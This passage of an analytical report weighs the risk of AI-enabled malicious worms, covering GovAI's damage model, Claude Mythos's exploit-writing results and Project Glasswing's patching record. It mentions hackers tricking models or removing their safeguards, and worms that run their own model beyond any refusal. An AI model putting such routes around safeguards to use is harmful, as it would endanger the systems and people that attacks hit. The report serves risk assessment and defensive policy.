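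The most detailed estimate of the damage comes from GovAI's study. Halstead and Righetti considered only worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines, and counted only economic losses. They left out botnets, espionage, harm to patients, and data theft, which was the purpose of many of the AI-assisted attacks that investigators have seen so far. The total damage from AI-enabled malware could therefore be well above their figures.

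### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

Almost no reliable figures exist for the cost of worms. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the email worm SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate of NotPetya's damage that explained its method. Crosignani and colleagues added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared businesses that depended on those companies with similar businesses that did not, and estimated a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total of $9.1 billion is worth about $12 billion today.

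This estimate may be too high, because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every Ukrainian company, although about 75% of the infections were in Ukraine. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the country's losses, gives only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti put more weight on the academic study and settled on roughly $10 billion, or about $17,000 per infected machine.

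There is no comparable study of WannaCry. If each of its 230,000 infections had cost as much as one of NotPetya's, the total would be $4 billion. This is probably an upper limit, since WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up English hospitals' losses to the whole world gives about $1 billion, but Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in the assumptions this requires.

### How much worse a worm could be

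The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya could have spread much further. A researcher stopped WannaCry after seven hours, NotPetya's makers kept it from jumping between networks, and many computer owners had already installed the patch.

WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours before it stopped. At that rate, it would have needed another 13 hours to reach all of the roughly 400 million computers with the flaw, if none had been patched. At the same cost per machine, the damage would have been $3.9 trillion, a figure Halstead and Righetti reject as too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of targets, and owners disconnect their machines. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so further infections cost it less.

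Counting only the cost of replacing computers gives a much lower figure. A Ukrainian official claimed that NotPetya destroyed 5% of the country's computers. Replacing 5% of the world's two billion computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, apparently because of an arithmetical error. Neither figure includes lost business.

The insurer Lloyd's published scenarios in 2019 in which ransomware spreads by email and encrypts 30 million to about 73 million computers. The losses range from $85 billion to $193 billion, or roughly $2,600 to $2,800 per computer. A worm that needed no action by users might spread further than in these scenarios. But security has improved since 2017, and Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected. Halstead and Righetti concluded that a major worm today might cause $10 billion to $150 billion in damage.

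### Who is able, and who is willing?

To estimate how likely such an attack is, Halstead and Righetti divided attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. For each class, they multiplied the chance that an attacker is able to launch a damaging worm by the chance that at least one is willing to. If the results for the five classes are p₁ to p₅, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

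P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

Multiplying the probability of an attack, P, by the damage it would do gives the expected damage, which is an average over good and bad years. For example, a 20% chance of a $10 billion attack has an expected damage of $2 billion.

GovAI also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. These are the median answers without any further progress in AI:

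| Attacker | Able to write an elite exploit: GovAI | Experts | Super-forecasters | At least one willing to launch a worm: GovAI | Experts | Super-forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hacker | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 6% | 1% | 25% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 27% | 70% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
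| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 95% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The people most willing to launch a worm are the least able to, but AI could make them more capable. GovAI estimates that a professional hacker who was given an elite exploit would have an 8% chance of building the rest of the worm. With GovAI's median figures, the formula gives about a 4% chance of an attack per year, with nearly all of the risk coming from states. The historical rate is higher, at two attacks in about 16 years, but both used leaked exploits.

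The study then supposes that AI enables a quarter of professional hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and that anyone can download the model without safeguards. If nothing else changed, the chance of an attack from this class would rise from almost nothing to 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7% a year. If AI also raised the chance of completing the rest of the worm from 8% to 50%, the annual chance of an attack would be about 11%. Such help seems likely, since a model that can write exploits is probably good at other programming too.

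The full model uses ranges instead of single figures, and in this scenario it estimates an increase in expected damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. It covers only the first major worm in a year, because that attack might change the likelihood of later ones by inspiring imitators or frightening owners into improving their security.

The model could underestimate the risk from large groups. Multiplying the two chances works well if about one professional hacker is willing. If 100 were willing, and each independently had a 2% chance of being able, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was able. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, they might have done better to include the number of attackers separately.

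### A small survey, and forecasts that look late

GovAI ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, had thirteen superforecasters but only four experts, so each expert figure in the table is the median of four answers. GovAI chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the study.

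In the first wave, GovAI also asked directly about the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. The median expert estimate was 41% if AI reached the ability in the scenario, and the median superforecaster estimate was 15%. Both were at least three times the estimates without that ability. With it, the median estimate of total expected damage rose from $15 billion to $67 billion among experts, and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters.

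Halstead and Righetti find even the lower figure in each of these pairs implausible, because past worms of this kind have caused about $1 billion a year on average. The expected increase is more informative than the dollar amounts. Both groups expected the risk to grow roughly three to five times by either measure.

The sharpest disagreement was over groups of about ten experienced hackers, such as criminal gangs. GovAI put the chance that at least one would launch a damaging worm at 4%, and the median superforecaster put it at 90%. GovAI's figure is low because no such group is known to have released a worm to cause widespread destruction, although many could have. Gangs usually earn more and attract less police attention by attacking chosen victims. But the record can't show what terrorists would do, since few if any have been able to release such a worm.

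The respondents also forecast when AI would have the ability described in the scenario. The study's summary gives median dates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. All four dates now look late. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws.

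Mythos also built an exploit that needed no password or user action to take full control of machines running FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. The exploit met every part of GovAI's definition of an elite exploit except reach, because too few machines run FreeBSD. Expert teams with large computing budgets produced the results, while the scenario concerns moderately skilled hackers. Even so, Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a model this capable would meet their threshold if its developer released the weights without safeguards.

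### Does a damaging worm need an elite exploit?

GovAI calls elite exploits the main bottleneck in making a damaging worm. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for such an exploit, which supports this view, because the price would fall if many of the world's tens of thousands of professional hackers could write one. A preliminary count in the study found only about four elite exploits in real attacks between 2020 and 2024, and about five in 2025.

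But the worm that Guan and colleagues built spread through many known flaws and insecure settings, without needing an elite exploit. If such a worm can do serious damage outside the laboratory, the scarcity of elite exploits offers less protection than GovAI's model suggests.

The two studies mostly describe different kinds of outbreak. Halstead and Righetti explicitly exclude worms that change their own code after release, but name them as one possible way around the bottleneck, along with worms that combine many weaker exploits and worms that need some user action. They also accept that AI might make these worms possible before it makes elite exploits common.

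An adaptive worm has to work out each attack, so it spreads more slowly than a worm with an elite exploit that works on millions of machines, but it can enter machines that have nothing in common. Guan and colleagues argue that attackers used to have to choose between tailoring an attack to one valuable target and sending a fixed attack to everyone. An adaptive worm can tailor its attacks to many targets, so a small firm that no skilled hacker would have bothered with becomes worth attacking.

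Neither study estimates the damage from a slow worm, but GovAI's figures allow a rough calculation. At the Lloyd's figure of $2,600 per machine, a worm would have to infect about 385,000 computers to do $1 billion of damage. At NotPetya's $17,000, it would have to infect about 59,000. Both per-machine figures are for computers, mostly at companies. Wiping a $55 television box would cost its owner far less, so a household worm could infect millions of devices and still do less direct damage than WannaCry.

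A slow worm would therefore have to spread through many companies before anyone stopped it, and companies are more likely than households to notice an infection. Attackers could delay the destructive part until the worm had infected enough machines. The attack would then seem as sudden to its victims as WannaCry, but the worm would first have to stay hidden for weeks or months. The Toronto worm did not try to hide, so the experiment can't show whether a worm could stay hidden that long.

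GovAI's bottleneck argument is therefore convincing for a worm that spreads around the world in a day, but less convincing for damaging worms in general. A future worm could also use an elite exploit where it works and find another way into patched machines. NotPetya did a simple version of this with stolen passwords.

### How big a step was Claude Mythos?

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools.

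Outsiders disagreed about whether this caution was justified. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model develops exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models equal, partly because they tested an earlier version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum.

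It was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were searching much harder. In curl, a file-transfer tool that people had already checked with several AI scanners, the maintainers confirmed one of the five flaws Mythos reported, and it was of low severity. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

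Many security professionals thought governments had overreacted. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real advance but saw little evidence of how it would change actual attacks, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggested much depended on how well people directed such models and checked their results.

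The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems.

The attacks that Google and the FBI described later in 2026 mostly relied on known flaws, stolen logins and insecure settings, and often used cheaper models. This supports the sceptics' view of Mythos, but it also means attackers did not have to wait for a model like it.

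### More flaws found than fixed

Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries.

Anthropic also searched open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Since May, Anthropic (2026) has reported many more flaws to these maintainers:

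| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled. Some of these are probably false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. Maintainers had asked for some of the unchecked reports, but several also asked Anthropic to slow down.

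Companies that repair their own code have been faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These companies had paid staff and did not have to wait for a volunteer to read a report.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found problems in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's dashboard then showed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed list behind it showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check these comparisons against the published list.

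In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic asks the public to trust results it won't publish in detail. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so some secrecy is unavoidable. The details should come out as maintainers fix the flaws, and outsiders can then judge the rest of the claims.

Anthropic's dashboard does not track how many of these flaws attackers have used. Even the 22 zero-days Google saw attackers exploit in August 2026 are far fewer than the tens of thousands of possible flaws that one company's models have found. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of either the danger or the benefit.

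### When does AI help attackers more?

Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a good model can find. Defenders find 80 of them, and an attacker searching independently finds 50. If the defenders repair all 80, about 10 of the 50 flaws the attacker found still work. If they repair only 12% of the 80, about 45 still work, and the attacker may need only one.

If attackers and defenders use similar models, they may find mostly the same flaws. This helps defenders who repair quickly, because each repair is more likely to close a flaw that an attacker has also found. But until defenders repair a flaw they have found, an attacker can probably find it too.

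Halstead and Righetti expect a more capable model to increase the risk of worms for two weeks to three months after its release, because AI speeds up writing exploits and patches more than it speeds up installing patches. Defenders might begin to benefit after six to twelve months, as companies replace old software with versions that they have checked with AI before release.

The dangerous period may last longer for many organisations. Halstead and Righetti assume that owners install 90% of patches for widely used software within three months. This is reasonable for home computers that update automatically, but Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the exploited flaws it studied.

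Whether AI favours attackers also depends on who is defending. A browser maker can find a flaw, fix it and send the update to most users within days, so AI may already help browser makers more than it helps attackers. A hospital gains little from using AI to find more flaws in old equipment that nobody can patch.

In the long run, much depends on whether well-maintained software runs out of flaws that a model can find. The curl result is encouraging, because Mythos found little that earlier tools had missed. But Mythos also found a flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD that people had overlooked for 27 years, and programmers keep writing new code. Attackers could still use stolen passwords even if software had no flaws.

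### Restricted release and early access

GovAI's survey compared three ways of releasing a model that can develop elite exploits. The developer could publish the weights without safeguards, keep the model on its own servers and train it to refuse hacking requests, or give selected defenders full access for four months before publishing the weights.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either restriction would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled hackers, because more skilled hackers could trick the model or steal its weights. Safeguards also hinder defenders, who ask for much the same help as attackers. Anthropic therefore exempts security professionals from some safeguards after checking who they are.

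Anthropic later released Fable, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. It suspended Fable in June 2026 after a US export-control order, but newer versions are now publicly available. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can also close the account of a user who gets past a refusal.

Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough for defenders, and Project Glasswing suggests they were right about open-source software. Almost five months after the project began, Anthropic had counted only 421 patched open-source flaws. Early access worked better for companies like Mozilla that could repair and distribute their own software. Volunteers would need money or staff as well as a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed.

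### Removing hacking material from training

A developer can also try to make a model worse at hacking before releasing it, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Toronto experiment suggests that this may have little effect. Guan and colleagues distinguish a model's knowledge from its reasoning ability, and their harness supplied much of the specialised knowledge that their small model lacked. A model trained without material about cyberattacks would still have general reasoning and programming skills, and an attacker could use a similar harness to supply the missing knowledge.

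### The dispute over open-weight models

The best argument for open-weight models is that many defenders have no other way to get a capable model they control. Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, but millions of others run software that needs checking. With an open-weight model, a hospital or a volunteer can search private code for flaws without sending it to an outside company, and no company can refuse the request or close the account. Epoch AI cites the startup AISLE's finding that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Researchers also need models they can run in isolation, as the Toronto group did.

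However, a developer cannot take back weights it has published or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards. Guan and colleagues point out that refusals and limits on use have no effect on a worm that runs its own model. Open release also gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, although defenders need longer to put it to use.

The harm from releasing a model depends on what people can already download. An open-weight model that is no better at hacking than existing ones adds little danger, and withholding it would mainly inconvenience defenders. A model that let thousands more people write elite exploits would add much more. Delaying its release would give system owners time to install patches, provided that defenders had access in the meantime and no competitor released a similar model first. The evidence is stronger for delaying the release of a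 few unusually capable models than for restricting open-weight models in general.

### Testing, standards and incident reports

Papernot's three proposals address different parts of the problem. Testing new models without an internet connection would reduce the chance that one escapes or attacks a real system during development, but it would do nothing to stop a criminal who downloads a finished model.

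An international body that set standards for training and containing models could do more, but only if it covered the developers of open-weight models and acted before they published the weights. One country's rules would not be enough, because attackers can download a model from anywhere. Papernot's proposal does not include a way for governments to agree on such standards or enforce them.

Compulsory incident reporting would be easier to introduce because it wouldn't restrict anyone's access to a model. It would help researchers develop countermeasures sooner, as Papernot argued in the interview eNCA published. Reports would also help replace some of the guesses in GovAI's model, such as how often criminal groups try to build worms and how much AI helps them.
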